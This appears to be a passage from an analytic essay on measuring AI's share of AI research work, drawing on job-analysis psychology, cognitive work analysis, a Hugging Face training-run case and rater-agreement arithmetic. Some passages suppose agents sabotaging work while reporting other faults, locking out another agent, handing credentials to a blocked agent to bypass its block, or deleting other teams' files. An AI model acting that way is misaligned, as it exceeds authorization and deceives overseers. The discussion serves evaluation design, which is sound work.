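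More detail is not always worth the effort. Sanchez and Levine describe a 1980 experiment in which personnel specialists devised very similar hiring exams even though their job descriptions came from different methods of analysis. They suggest that detail may matter little for simple uses, such as grouping jobs into families, and more for complex ones, such as deciding what a training course should contain. By the same reasoning, a coarse task list could be enough to show that AI does much more of the research than it did last year, but finding the one step where a failure would be disastrous takes a finer list, at least around that step.

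### What job-performance research finds missing

Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study how people perform at work, have a more basic objection than the size of the tasks. Putka and colleagues wrote their review for the centre that develops O\*NET, where Lewis works, so this criticism of task lists comes from inside. Of the 19 core studies of AI's effect on work that they examined, 16 used O\*NET data. Most of the research judged jobs mainly by their tasks, and very little of it drew on what psychologists had learned about job analysis and job performance. Because studies that use the same database share its omissions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

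Putka and colleagues distinguish between a micro approach, which rates elements of a job such as tasks or skills and combines the ratings, and a macro approach, which judges the job as a whole. They argue that adding up separate ratings can miss how tasks depend on one another and what order they must be done in. A flat inventory loses the same information when it leaves out the plans. Most studies have nonetheless used the micro approach.

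The second gap is contextual performance, a concept that the psychologists Walter Borman and Stephan Motowidlo developed in the 1990s. Task performance is the core technical work that a job description covers. Contextual performance is behaviour that supports the organizational and social setting of that work, such as cooperating, helping colleagues, volunteering to train a new recruit or putting in effort beyond the formal role. For example, an engineer performs a task when she repairs the pipeline, but warning another team that the same supplier is about to break their pipeline is contextual performance and isn't on anyone's task list. Sanchez and Levine had complained in 2001 that task inventories covered only activities within a single job and so neglected dealings between workers.

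Adaptive performance, a related but different concept, is a change in behaviour in response to a changed situation, as when the engineer drops her usual procedure because the supplier has gone bankrupt. Pulakos and colleagues produced one of the main taxonomies of it. Putka and colleagues left adaptive performance out of their main proposals because researchers disagree about whether adaptation is a trait of the person, a process or a kind of performance.

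Their remedy is a set of sixteen indices for O\*NET: four for knowledge and skills, four for task performance, four for contextual performance, and four for the job overall. Most come in pairs, one for automation and one for augmentation. Automation here means AI acting without human approval, a strict definition that would exclude all of the research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic.

The most useful part of the design is the comparison it allows between the micro and macro approaches. One index would rate each task separately, and those ratings could be averaged across an occupation. Another would rate the occupation's tasks together. Any gap between the two would suggest how much the separate ratings had missed. But the indices are still proposals, and the ratings would come from language models. Because O\*NET has no lists of contextual behaviours, models would also have to write those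 lists before rating them. Putka and colleagues plan to use several models, run each one repeatedly and compare the results with earlier indices and expert ratings. Repetition can show that the models are consistent, but they could all miss the same things about how the tasks in a job fit together.

### Which omitted behaviours bear on danger

Putka and colleagues expect AI to have far less effect on contextual behaviour, such as reporting problems, than on tasks, and they infer that existing research may have overstated how much of a job AI can automate. They give no data for this expectation. Even if it is right, it is more reassuring about employment than about danger. An employer whose AI never reports problems will still need human staff, but an agent that does every task and never reports problems is more dangerous than an equally capable agent that reports them. Poor contextual performance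 is therefore no reason to lower an estimate of danger.

Raising problems has the clearest connection. If the agent reports that it dropped two percent of the records, an engineer can stop the training run; otherwise the engineer may not learn of the loss until the finished model performs badly in Thai. Good reporting in a test is still limited evidence, because a competent saboteur could report every fault except the ones it caused.

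Noticing problems it wasn't assigned to look for can make an agent safer or more dangerous, depending on what it does next. Suppose the agent sees that a second agent is patching the same file. It could tell a person, or it could lock the other agent out and carry on. Managers tend to praise employees who show initiative beyond their formal role, but an agent with an administrator's password that shows the same initiative may take actions no one authorized. Both responses would score well on a rating scale designed for employees, so an evaluator should score noticing, reporting and unrequested action separately.

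Helping others needs similar care. An agent that explains its repair to the next engineer makes oversight easier, but one that gives its password to a second agent whose access is blocked helps that agent get around the block. Adaptive performance lets an agent accomplish more alone, since long projects rarely go as expected, but it could also help the agent get around a safeguard.

Other contextual behaviours matter mainly in people. Keeping up colleagues' morale and working late out of loyalty help a company run, but an evaluator learns little about danger from an agent's failure to do them. Putka and colleagues exclude motivation from their indices because psychologists define it as a person's choice to direct effort and persist. They see possible parallels in AI agents, such as the computing power an agent receives and the rules for when it stops, but these may just reflect its developers'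 decisions. An agent's "commitment" to its developer's aims does matter for safety, but it is a matter of propensity, which performance ratings measure poorly.

Some of these behaviours are fairly easy to test. An evaluator can assign the pipeline repair and plant a second fault nearby without mentioning it in the instructions. The agent may miss it, report it, fix it after asking or fix it without asking. A score for the repair alone would not distinguish between these four outcomes.

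### Lists from records and lists that stand still

A task list reconstructed from documents and messages, like Anthropic's, can be only as complete as those records. Sanchez and Levine favoured electronic records but warned that such data often lack the rich detail of an interview. Some work leaves no record, as when an engineer glances at a graph and decides that the training run is healthy, or a researcher thinks about an experiment over lunch and drops the idea.

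People can be unaware of such work even while they are doing it. Annett describes skilled machine operators who could not say which cues they used for an important decision. Researchers blocked one source of information after another and found that the operators relied on the sound of the machinery, which no log or message would have recorded. Everyone would have expected them to rely on the look of the product.

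Agents, by contrast, typically log the commands they run. A list built from records may therefore cover AI's work more fully than human work, and overstate how much AI leads. If a fraction $u$ of the work leaves no record and AI leads none of it, a measured share of 26 percent is really $26(1-u)$ percent, or about 21 percent if a fifth of the work is missing. That correction is significant, but too small to explain a rise from under 1 percent in six months. The missing fifth could still include most of the judgment, which would make it more important than its hours suggest.

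A frozen list also excludes the work that AI itself creates. Code review is one example. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* links Anthropic's code-review bottleneck to Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a process you cannot speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Another example is monitoring agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or more than 20,000 actions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about fifty of the highest-priority ones go to human reviewers. A list written before companies used agents would not include reviewing those transcripts. Anthropic's July 2026 basket can include monitoring that staff already did that month, but not kinds of work that began later.

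The omission can make AI's share look too high. Suppose a frozen list covers 100 hours of work and AI leads 50 of them, but supervising the AI takes people another 20 hours. The frozen score is 50 percent, while AI leads only 50 of the 120 total hours, or about 42 percent. If AI later took over the supervision, the frozen score would stay at 50 percent, even though people no longer checked the AI's work.

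Updating the list every month would solve this but would lose the comparability that a fixed list provides. An evaluator can instead add a new list each year while keeping the old one, and grade both for the same month so that readers can see how much of the change in results comes from switching lists.

Broader entries also last longer. Sanchez and Levine observed that detailed job descriptions were going out of date quickly and that analysts were turning to broader terms. An entry for writing memos may become obsolete, but one for making sure the next team can use the results will probably survive. An evaluator could keep such goals fixed for years and revise the operations beneath them as methods change. However, a broad goal is harder to grade, since an agent might meet it in ways its writer didn't anticipate.

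## Whether a list of steps can describe open-ended work

Cognitive engineers study how people think and decide at work, usually to design better tools for them. Many object to task lists even when the lists are complete and every task is a sensible size. They argue that nobody can write down the right steps for open-ended work in advance, because the right steps depend on what goes wrong.

### Three kinds of model

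The argument comes mainly from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer whose group at Denmark's Risø laboratory studied nuclear plant operators, and from Kim Vicente, who turned Rasmussen's ideas into a method. They distinguish three ways to model work. A normative model sets out how people should do the work, as an operating procedure does. A descriptive model records how people do it now. A formative model identifies the limits that any reasonable way of working has to stay within. *Cognitive Work Analysis Across the System Life Cycle* says it does this "without explicitly identifying specific sequences of actions".

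Normative models fail when something happens that their writers did not foresee. For example, if a data-cleaning program crashes after saving half the records, following an instruction to rerun any crashed program duplicates that half. To handle this well, an engineer has to depart from the instruction. A descriptive model has much the same weakness, because it contains only people's responses to earlier disturbances.

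In *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990) add that modern work often has no stable routines to describe. They conclude that designers of information systems should give people a "resource envelope", a set of information and means within which they can improvise, rather than start from existing procedures.

Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's list are both descriptive in this sense, since they start from research as people do it now. If the critique is right, a high score on either shows that AI does well in the kinds of situations people have already faced.

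### A training run as a task list

Hardly any developers publish detailed accounts of their research going wrong. *The Smol Training Playbook*, by engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models, describes a training run that went wrong repeatedly. The engineers were training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 11 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The run used 384 GPUs, the chips that do the calculations. The engineers had already tested each design change in smaller runs.

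Within hours of the launch, throughput (the number of tokens processed per second) collapsed. The drops coincided with slow disk reads. The 24 terabytes of training data were on storage shared with other teams, and the storage system had begun moving parts of the data to slower remote disks during the run. The engineers copied the data onto every machine, but the drops continued and became sharper. They reproduced the problem on single machines, which ruled out faulty hardware, and found that it shrank when they planned a shorter run. The remaining cause was the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model, which was building an index that grew with the planned number of training steps. They replaced it with the loader from an earlier model, fixed a problem with the order of the data and relaunched.

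SmolLM3's training looked fine for two days, with prediction error falling and benchmark scores rising. After about a trillion tokens, the engineers compared it with saved versions of its predecessor, SmolLM2, and found that it was doing worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point, despite being almost twice the size and having better data. The engineers had split the model across pairs of GPUs, and a bug gave both halves the same random starting values instead of different ones. They fixed the bug within a day and restarted training from the beginning.

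A task list for monitoring this run might look like this:

1. Watch throughput, prediction error and the state of the hardware.
2. Investigate when a reading leaves its normal range.
3. Find the cause.
4. Fix it and restart the run.
5. Test saved versions of the model and compare them with earlier models.

A list of steps describes the throughput failure well. The engineers expected between 13,500 and 14,000 tokens per second, so both the problem and the fix were obvious. An evaluator could give an AI the slow run and check whether the speed recovers.

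In the second failure, everything on the dashboard stayed within its normal range. Task 5, already part of the team's routine, exposed the bug, so a list of steps can catch some unexpected problems. But the task produces only two columns of scores, and both were rising. Someone still had to recognize that a larger model with better data should be ahead, take the shortfall seriously and decide whether it justified starting again. Epoch AI's description of monitoring ends with restoring a run to "a healthy trajectory", but nearly all the judgment in the second failure went into deciding what "healthy" meant.

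### The same run as goals and constraints

Rasmussen and Vicente's alternative is cognitive work analysis, which maps what the work has to achieve and the constraints on how anyone can achieve it. In Vicente's version it has five phases:

1. Work domain analysis describes what the system is for and what it has to work with, whoever does the work. For SmolLM3, this includes the intended model, the data and the GPUs.
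2. Control task analysis identifies what needs achieving in particular situations, such as keeping the GPUs supplied with data when a machine dies.
3. Strategies analysis lists different ways to achieve it, such as downloading the data again or keeping a spare machine loaded.
4. Social organization analysis covers who does what and how they communicate. The team might share the choice of strategy with whoever manages the storage.
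5. Worker competencies analysis establishes what knowledge and skill this requires of the people involved.

Other versions divide the work differently. Rasmussen and colleagues use seven dimensions, and Lintern (2009) uses six stages in *Analysis of Cognitive Work for Large-Scale Socio-Technical Systems*. Lintern explains that the versions all assume that workers in a complex system face many constraints but are free to act flexibly within them, including when something unanticipated happens.

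The main product of the first phase is an abstraction hierarchy, which describes one system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Each level gives the reasons for the level below and the means for the level above. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, in *Work Domain Analysis*, illustrate the method with a home. A boiler, say, is there to heat the rooms, and heating the rooms serves comfort but competes with keeping the bills down. A hierarchy for SmolLM3 might look like this:

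| Level | In the training run |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A model small enough for a phone that is better than its predecessor at reasoning and in several languages |
| Values and priorities | Learning per hour of computing; finishing in the reserved time; leaving other teams' work undisturbed |
| General functions | Supplying data, updating the model, saving and testing versions of it |
| Technical processes | Disk reads, network transfers, calculations split across GPUs |
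| Physical resources | 48 machines with 384 GPUs, three kinds of storage, 24 terabytes of data |

The task list gives the engineers' response to the storage problem only as "fix it". The hierarchy shows the options they weighed. Reading the data from remote storage was too slow. Copying it to each machine was fast, but a replacement for a failed machine would need an hour and a half to load. They chose to keep a spare machine loaded with the data and use it for other jobs until it was needed. Later, as the reserved time ran down, they replaced the faulty data loader instead of repairing it, though they warn that too many such shortcuts make a system hard to maintain. Repairing it might have been the better choice if they had had more time.

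The decision to restart was a similar trade-off. The engineers expected the flawed run to produce a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost, which would have defeated its purpose. If they had found the bug after 10 trillion tokens, finishing the run might have made more sense. The same steps of finding the bug, fixing it and restarting were therefore good judgment when the engineers took them, but might have been wasteful later in the run.

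The hierarchy also helps in thinking about danger. Suppose an agent restores throughput by deleting other teams' files from the shared storage. It has completed every task on the list but violated a constraint in the second row of the table, "leave other teams' work undisturbed". Whoever wrote that constraint need not have thought of deletion. A constraint can cover harmful methods that nobody anticipated, which a list of permitted or forbidden steps cannot. But it only works if someone thinks of it and someone checks whether the agent has followed it.

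### Plans and procedures in practice

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman reached a related conclusion from watching people use a photocopier. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) describes a machine whose help system treated each user's actions as steps in a plan. The system could detect only a few actions, such as opening a cover or pressing a button. When users misunderstood an instruction but happened to do something that fitted the plan, the system continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

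Suchman regarded plans as resources for action that do not determine what people do. A canoeist may study some rapids and plan a route through them, but must respond to the current once in the water. Suchman called this response situated action. The plan is still useful because it puts the canoe in a good starting position. On this view, an evaluator who checks only whether an agent followed a sensible plan learns little about how well the agent will cope with conditions that arise during the task.

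The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel similarly distinguished between work as done and work as imagined by managers and the people who write procedures. People depart from procedures because time, information and equipment are never quite what the procedure assumed. Hollnagel stresses that these adjustments are why things usually go right, and also why they sometimes go wrong. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook likewise say that the ordinary duties of people who run complex systems include working around obstacles and closing "gaps between plans and real situations".

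Hollnagel developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to study such adjustments. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes six aspects of each: its input, output, preconditions, resources, control and timing. The analyst then considers how each function normally varies and how that variation affects other functions through these aspects. Several ordinary variations can reinforce one another, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance, and this can result in accidents.

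The SmolLM3 storage problem fits this pattern. Other teams stored their files as usual, the full dataset was larger than the ones in the trial runs, and the storage system moved data to remote disks as designed. None of these functions had broken down, so each could have passed a separate test, but together they stalled the run. Like the abstraction hierarchy, FRAM splits work into parts, but it keeps the connections between them.

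Such a diagram is much easier to draw after the failure than before it. Woods and Cook describe research in which anesthesiologists judged the quality of care in cases with the same facts but different outcomes. They consistently rated the care substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral. An evaluator who grades an AI's decisions after learning how they turned out can expect to make the same mistake, and may give a good grade to a reckless agent that was lucky. Grading each decision by what the agent could have known at the time would be better.

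### Noticing a problem that nobody has pointed out

The psychologist Gary Klein and other researchers study macrocognition, the mental work that people do in real settings. It includes sensemaking (working out what is going on), replanning and problem detection. Lintern contrasts it with microcognition, the processes that psychologists study in laboratories. *Macrocognition* (Klein, Ross and colleagues, 2003) argues that any analysis of a system is incomplete unless it describes the cognition needed to do the work.

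Of the three, problem detection matters most for testing AI, because tests often leave it out. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) point out that controlled experiments usually present people with the problem, so nobody has to discover it. Similarly, an evaluator who tells an AI that a training run has slowed down and asks for the cause isn't testing whether the AI would have noticed the slowdown.

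An older theory held that people detect a problem once the small discrepancies they notice add up to a threshold. Klein and colleagues compared this theory with accounts from a collection of more than 1,000 incidents involving nurses, firefighters, weather forecasters, naval officers and others, and found that it did not fit. What people treated as a discrepancy depended on how they already understood the situation, and detecting the problem often meant changing that understanding.

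In one of the incidents, a trainee nurse noticed that a baby's temperature was falling and turned up the heat in the incubator. Her instructor walked past and noticed the baby's mottled skin and slightly rounded belly. The instructor then found that the baby's temperature had dropped at each of four readings and that a small wound from a blood test was still bleeding. She fetched a doctor at once, because together these signs suggested a serious infection. The trainee's response would have been right if the baby had only been cold. As with SmolLM3's rising scores, everyone could see the readings, but someone had to recognize that they belonged to a different problem.

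Klein and colleagues also warn that when a system has several faults, people may blame the first one they find for all the symptoms. The SmolLM3 engineers briefly did this when they thought moving the data had solved their throughput problem. Software engineering has similar research, including an ACM Queue article that describes how people keep critical software running by responding to anomalies, coordinating with others and revising their picture of the system.

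The evidence is only suggestive. Klein and colleagues looked for revealing incidents and treat the accounts as a source of hypotheses. Their review shows that noticing a problem can depend on reinterpreting the whole situation, but they did not count how often this or any other pattern occurred.

### Asking experts about their decisions

Experts often can't explain their judgment in general terms, so researchers ask them about particular events. The critical decision method, which Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, is an interview about one real and difficult incident. Lintern describes four passes through it:

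1. The expert and the interviewer choose an incident in which the expert's decisions mattered.
2. They put the events on a timeline and check the order.
3. They go back over each decision in detail. The interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what information was available and what made the situation seem familiar or difficult.
4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions. A SmolLM3 engineer might have to say what they would have done if the new model had only drawn level with the old one.

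The interviewers ask mainly about what the expert saw and knew. According to Klein and colleagues, they avoid simply asking why the expert made a decision.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) uses the method to study how nurses in neonatal intensive care recognize necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40 percent of the babies who develop it. Its early signs are subtle, and almost any premature baby shows some of them at some point. Interviewers spoke with 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones for up to two hours each. They asked each nurse about a case where the nurse had rightly suspected the disease, then about a false alarm and a missed case.

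The researchers split the accounts at every point where a nurse's view of the situation changed, which gave 117 shifts. Two people independently coded a fifth of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.81 on which signs a nurse had noticed and how worried the nurse was, but only 0.50 on what the nurse then did.

Textbooks listed the signs without separating early from late ones, but the nurses looked for combinations. One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, made them watch more closely. Two or more, together with signs of infection, usually led them to alert a doctor or the nurse in charge. If they saw any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, they called a doctor immediately. They also interpreted every sign in light of each baby's history.

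The interviews therefore recovered useful knowledge that the books lacked but, to Militello's surprise, the two groups of nurses hardly differed in their strategies. Perhaps two years of nursing is enough to learn them, since even the least experienced nurses had that much. The study had only five nurses in the less experienced group, so it could easily have missed a difference. It also did not test whether teaching the strategies would help nurses catch the disease sooner. The study shows that the method can put some judgment into words, but it is much weaker evidence that those words capture what makes someone an expert.

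Medical researchers have nonetheless used interviews of this kind. In *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022) found 80 studies that had used cognitive task analysis to understand clinicians' decisions. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists weaknesses of the older technique behind the critical decision method: it depends on memory, its reliability is questionable, and experts are reluctant to have their performance examined.

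### How defenders of task analysis reply

Task analysts can answer that much of the critique targets a crude version of their work. Hierarchical task analysis, for example, includes goals and plans as well as steps. Some of the dispute is also about what "task" means. Lintern points out that Vicente defined a task as the actions for reaching a goal, and recommended analyzing "control tasks", the goals themselves. But leading users of cognitive task analysis later defined a task as something to be achieved, which is almost the same as Vicente's control task. Lintern thinks the only real disagreement is over whether to focus on tasks or on the wider work around them, and recommends doing both. Vicente also considered some form of task analysis indispensable in complex systems.

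Cognitive task analysis adds the decisions that a list of actions omits. The nurses' unspoken judgment became three rules that anyone can read, and an analyst could put them directly into a hierarchical plan. The same approach can improve how a team works. Lintern describes how Klinger and Klein studied an emergency team at a nuclear plant to find out who made the key decisions and which handoffs were essential. The plant rearranged the room, clarified people's roles and merged some positions. Exercises became quieter and less confused, and the workload fell even though the team was smaller.

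Practitioners have also accepted some of the criticism. Human Reliability's *Human factors safety critical task analysis (SCTA)*, a guide from a consultancy that teaches the method, urges analysts to consider both work as imagined and work as done before they become preoccupied with the rules for drawing boxes in a diagram.

A list of steps is a good way to describe well-specified work. When one of the SmolLM3 machines died, for example, the right response was simply to swap in the spare. Testing parts separately even helped with the bug that the lists made hardest to see. Because the engineers had already validated nearly every other difference between SmolLM3 and its predecessor, they could quickly narrow the search to the way they had split the model across GPUs.

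Cognitive work analysis, meanwhile, is "lengthy and costly", according to Rasmussen and colleagues. Each analysis requires interviews, documents and observation, which is why Cummings, Tappan and Mikkelsen (2013), in *One Work Analysis, Two Domains*, tried to reuse one in a second field. The method is also hard to validate. An analyst can check that a hierarchy agrees with the theory behind it, but Lintern admits that the link from such theory-based descriptions to a practical design is often obscure. Finally, the method yields no score, because it makes no sense to say that an AI has automated 40 percent of a constraint. A developer who wants to compare this year's models with last year's therefore still needs tasks.

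These replies justify using task analysis, but not assuming that a finished list covers open-ended work. A plan can include "if anything unusual happens, investigate", but a person or an AI still has to recognize the unusual event. The trainee nurse could have followed that plan and still not suspected an infection. Evaluators can reasonably use tasks to measure the foreseeable part of the work, as long as they don't base conclusions about the rest on those scores.

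### When the worker can try again

Cognitive engineers developed their methods for studying people, who are scarce, remember earlier tests, and can face a given emergency only once without knowing how it ends. Testing an AI system avoids some of this difficulty because an evaluator can restart it from the same point a thousand times.

The evaluator can check the result, and whether the AI stayed within the constraints, without knowing the right steps. If 40 agents fix a slow training run in 15 different ways, all of them can pass. The objection to lists of steps does not apply to a test like this, though it still applies to grading each step.

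Repetition also makes problem detection measurable. An evaluator could give an agent 100 training runs with a hidden fault and 100 healthy ones, without mentioning faults. If the agent raises the alarm in 90 of the faulty runs and five of the healthy ones, it is detecting faults. If it also raises the alarm in 85 of the healthy runs, it is raising alarms mostly regardless of whether there is a fault.

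An evaluator can turn the "what if" questions of the critical decision method into real experiments. If an agent notices that SmolLM3 is falling behind, the evaluator can remove the comparison with SmolLM2 and see whether the agent still notices. By changing one clue at a time, the evaluator can find out which clues the agent depends on without trusting its memory or its explanation of its reasons.

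However, repeating one problem shows only how much the AI varies on that problem. Suppose an evaluator picks $m$ problems at random from the kinds that could occur and has the AI attempt each one $n$ times. The uncertainty in its estimated success rate $\hat{p}$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation in success rates between problems and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variation between attempts at the same problem. More attempts shrink the second term but leave the first alone. For example, if an AI always solves half of all possible faults and never solves the other half, a test with ten faults has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, whether the AI attempts each fault once or a thousand times.

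The critique still applies to that first term, because evaluators can't sample at random from disturbances that nobody has imagined. Past incidents help because each one surprised someone, and the SmolLM3 bug would make a good test for an agent that had not read about it. But a collection of past incidents is still a descriptive model of the work.

The setting has to be realistic too. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) explains that researchers in this tradition do not study workers, tools and the outside world separately and then combine the results, because each changes what the others do. They often use "staged worlds", simulations that preserve the real demands of the job but let researchers control events. A copy of a training cluster, with its shared storage and other users, could be a staged world for testing an AI.

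One part of the critique may apply better to AI than to people. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, observed that an ant's path looks complicated mainly because the ground it crosses is complicated. Perspicacity's *Cognitive Systems Engineering* uses this image to explain why analysts should study the work situation as well as the worker. A list of human steps describes only one path through the work, and an AI may take a completely different one. An abstraction hierarchy describes the work situation instead. SmolLM3, for example, would have had to beat its predecessor within the available time and storage whether people or agents were in charge.

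Judgments whose consequences take weeks to appear remain hard to test. Using little compute, an evaluator can ask an agent a thousand times whether to restart SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens. If the answer is yes 950 times, the agent is consistent, but checking whether that answer was right would require also letting the flawed run continue to the end, which would occupy 384 GPUs for about a month.

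## Rating how far AI has taken over each task

Some work, such as the decision to restart SmolLM3's training, is too slow or expensive to test, so evaluators ask someone to rate the AI's part in it. Epoch AI's grades were its authors' own estimates, and Anthropic relies on ratings from a model and from staff. Psychologists know a good deal about such ratings from job analysis, where employers ask incumbents (the people who hold a job) which tasks they do, how often, and how much each one matters. Incumbents rate their own work rather than a machine's, but they also have to turn months of half-remembered work into a number.

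### Scoring the parts or the whole

A rater can score each part of the work and combine the scores by a rule, often averaging (a decomposed rating), or score the whole directly (a holistic rating). For example, an engineer could grade Claude separately on reading the pipeline's logs, finding the cause and writing the fix, then average the grades, or could give Claude one grade for keeping the pipeline running. Most of the research favors decomposed ratings, at least on consistency. A critic of task decomposition might still expect the single grade to be better, because the engineer can take into account how well the parts fitted together.

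For *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (1980), Cornelius and Lyness asked 115 workers from several organizations to rate their own jobs on 13 scales, covering what the job demanded and how motivating it was. They compared holistic ratings with two methods in which workers rated each task separately. In one, a formula combined the task ratings into a rating for the job. In the other, the workers rated the tasks and then judged the whole job themselves. Everyone repeated the exercise three to eight weeks later. According to Wesley Gray's summary, the correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.82 for the formula method, 0.80 for holistic ratings and 0.60 when workers rated the tasks and then judged the whole job.

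The formula also produced the best agreement between different incumbents. Holistic ratings did just as well when the researchers compared incumbents with supervisors and professional job analysts, so decomposition had only a limited advantage. Rating the tasks and then forming an overall impression came last on every measure.

Later studies found that holistic and decomposed ratings can differ considerably. *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis* (Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1988 experiment in which Butler and Harvey used the Position Analysis Questionnaire, a standard survey of what jobs require. Holistic ratings of its broad dimensions showed almost no agreement with decomposed ratings of the individual items. *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity* (Gibson, Harvey and Harris, 2007) reports a similar result for O\*NET,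 where people rate broad work activities on single scales. These ratings agreed poorly with combined ratings of specific activities from another questionnaire. Raters also agreed little with one another, and job holders tended to give higher ratings than analysts.

Poor convergence shows that at least one method is wrong, but not which one. Robert Harvey co-authored both studies and developed the decomposed questionnaire in the O\*NET comparison, so the two studies are not independent. *Call Me Old Fashioned* (2001), a Virginia Tech study, compared both methods with an outside analysis of the same work and found that decomposed ratings came closer to it. But agreement between raters was inadequate for every type of rater and every questionnaire, including the decomposed ones.

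Decomposition helps most when it makes the question easier. Sanchez and Levine (1994), in *The Impact of Raters' Cognition on Judgment Accuracy*, had 86 workers in three jobs rate either their tasks or the job as a whole. Rating tasks generally improved rating quality when the tasks were less complex than the job. Some AI research tasks may not meet that condition. "Restart the failed run" is much simpler than "train a good model", but "decide whether the results justify scaling up" may be nearly as hard to rate as the whole project. For some purposes, the method makes no difference. In a 1981 study that Morgeson and colleagues cite, a simple comparison of eight jobs in pairs sorted them into the same groups as a full task analysis.

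This evidence complicates the case against task decomposition. Asking Anthropic's researchers how much of the company's research Claude leads would probably give a less repeatable figure than asking about specific tasks. But the evidence does not resolve Putka and colleagues' complaint that separate ratings miss how tasks depend on one another, because raters can agree about every item on a list that leaves out integration. The experiments also compared two ways of asking people for an opinion, so the weaknesses of holistic opinions do not carry over to testing an AI by giving it a whole project and checking the outcome.

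Anthropic's index combines its nodes with a formula, the method that did best in the 1980 comparison. Within a node, however, the judge reads evidence about many separate tasks and then gives one grade, much like the incumbents who rated every task and then judged the whole. Models may not have the difficulty people had with this, because they can reread all the evidence. Anthropic could test this by having the judge grade each task separately, computing the node's level from those grades, and comparing it with the judge's single grade.

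### Where people's ratings go wrong

Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, list 16 ways in which people's ratings of work can go wrong:

| Type | Sources of inaccuracy |
|---|---|
| Social influence | Pressure to conform; groups moving towards extreme views; loss of motivation |
| Self-presentation | Managing others' impressions; giving socially desirable answers; giving the answer the questioner seems to want |
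| Limited capacity | Too much information; mental shortcuts; sorting things into ready-made categories |
| Biased processing | Carelessness; irrelevant information; too little information; order and contrast effects; halo effects; leniency or severity; effects of the rating method |

They took most of the list from other branches of psychology and made no claim about how large each error is in job analysis. Some errors, such as groups moving towards extreme views, matter little when each employee fills in the ratings alone. Several others seem likely when employees of an AI company rate its AI.

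Staff may overrate Claude's role because they know what their employer hopes to hear, and Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude is taking over more of the research. An engineer who is proud of a skill might instead play down Claude's part in it. Someone impressed by Claude's debugging might also give it a high grade for planning experiments, which would be a halo effect. A manager who sees only the finished code cannot tell how often an engineer had to correct Claude. Contrast effects are a particular problem for a monthly index, because raters may grade a strong new model's work as "leads" when they compare it with last month's, then find the same work ordinary a year later.

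Morgeson and colleagues tested for self-presentation in a 2004 experiment. They surveyed 431 office clerks at a large US public organization about 12 components of their work, such as preparing written materials. They randomly assigned some clerks to rate specific tasks and others to rate the same statements beginning with "ability to". Adding those words increased the number of items clerks claimed by an average of 0.8 per component. The survey also included 14 made-up items, such as "matrixing" court files. Clerks claimed about one of these when the items described tasks and about two when they described abilities.

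All the clerks also gave each component an overall rating. These ratings were higher than the average of the separate task ratings by about 0.2 points on a four-point frequency scale and 0.13 points on a three-point importance scale. The differences are modest, but the clerks had little to gain from giving high ratings, because the organization was only updating material for its examinations.

When 36 supervisors and 12 job analysts rated the same jobs, they did not consistently favour the "ability" statements, which suggests that the clerks were trying to make themselves look good. The researchers had no objective record of the work, so they inferred the inflation from differences between ratings. They also found that averages could hide the inflation, because the extra abilities that clerks claimed received low ratings and pulled the average for abilities slightly below the average for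 tasks.

For AI, the corresponding difference is between "can Claude recover a failed run?" and "did Claude recover the run that failed on Tuesday?" Someone can check the answer to the second question. An evaluator could also plant bogus items in a staff survey, for example by asking how much Claude helps with an internal tool that does not exist. This would catch false claims, which are a common problem. *Pay Attention!* (Morgeson, Spitzmuller and colleagues, 2016) mentions a study in which 57 percent of job holders claimed to do tasks they could not have done.

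The same article gives a reason not to rely only on the most experienced staff. In an experiment by Richman and Quiñones, people who had performed a task once estimated how often they had done each part of it more accurately than people who had performed it three times. Repeated events blur together in memory, so an engineer who has asked Claude for hundreds of repairs may remember the typical one and forget the few that went badly. METR (2026) raised related concerns about a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including its small sample and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

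### How well Anthropic's raters agree

Anthropic reports that its judge gave the same level as staff 59 percent of the time, while pairs of staff matched each other 35 percent of the time. The judge and staff were within one level of each other in 97 percent of cases. Raters will often land that close by chance when nearly all the grades fall on two or three levels, so the 97 percent figure is weaker support for the index than it seems.

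A rough estimate of that luck is possible from the published results. The arithmetic here is not Anthropic's. It takes 64 percent of ratings to be at "collaborates", 26 percent at "leads" and 10 percent at "assists". Two raters who picked levels at random in these proportions would agree exactly with probability

$$0.64^2 + 0.26^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.49$$

They would be more than one level apart only if one chose "assists" and the other "leads", so the probability of being within one level is

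$$1 - 2 \times 0.26 \times 0.10 \approx 0.95$$

Compared with these baselines, 59 percent exact agreement is modestly better than chance, and 97 percent agreement within one level is barely better.

The estimate uses approximate figures of 64 and 10 percent, because Anthropic gave only "over 90 percent" for work at "collaborates" or above, and some of the remaining work may be below "assists". It also assumes that shares of work equal shares of ratings, and that the judge uses each level as often as staff do.

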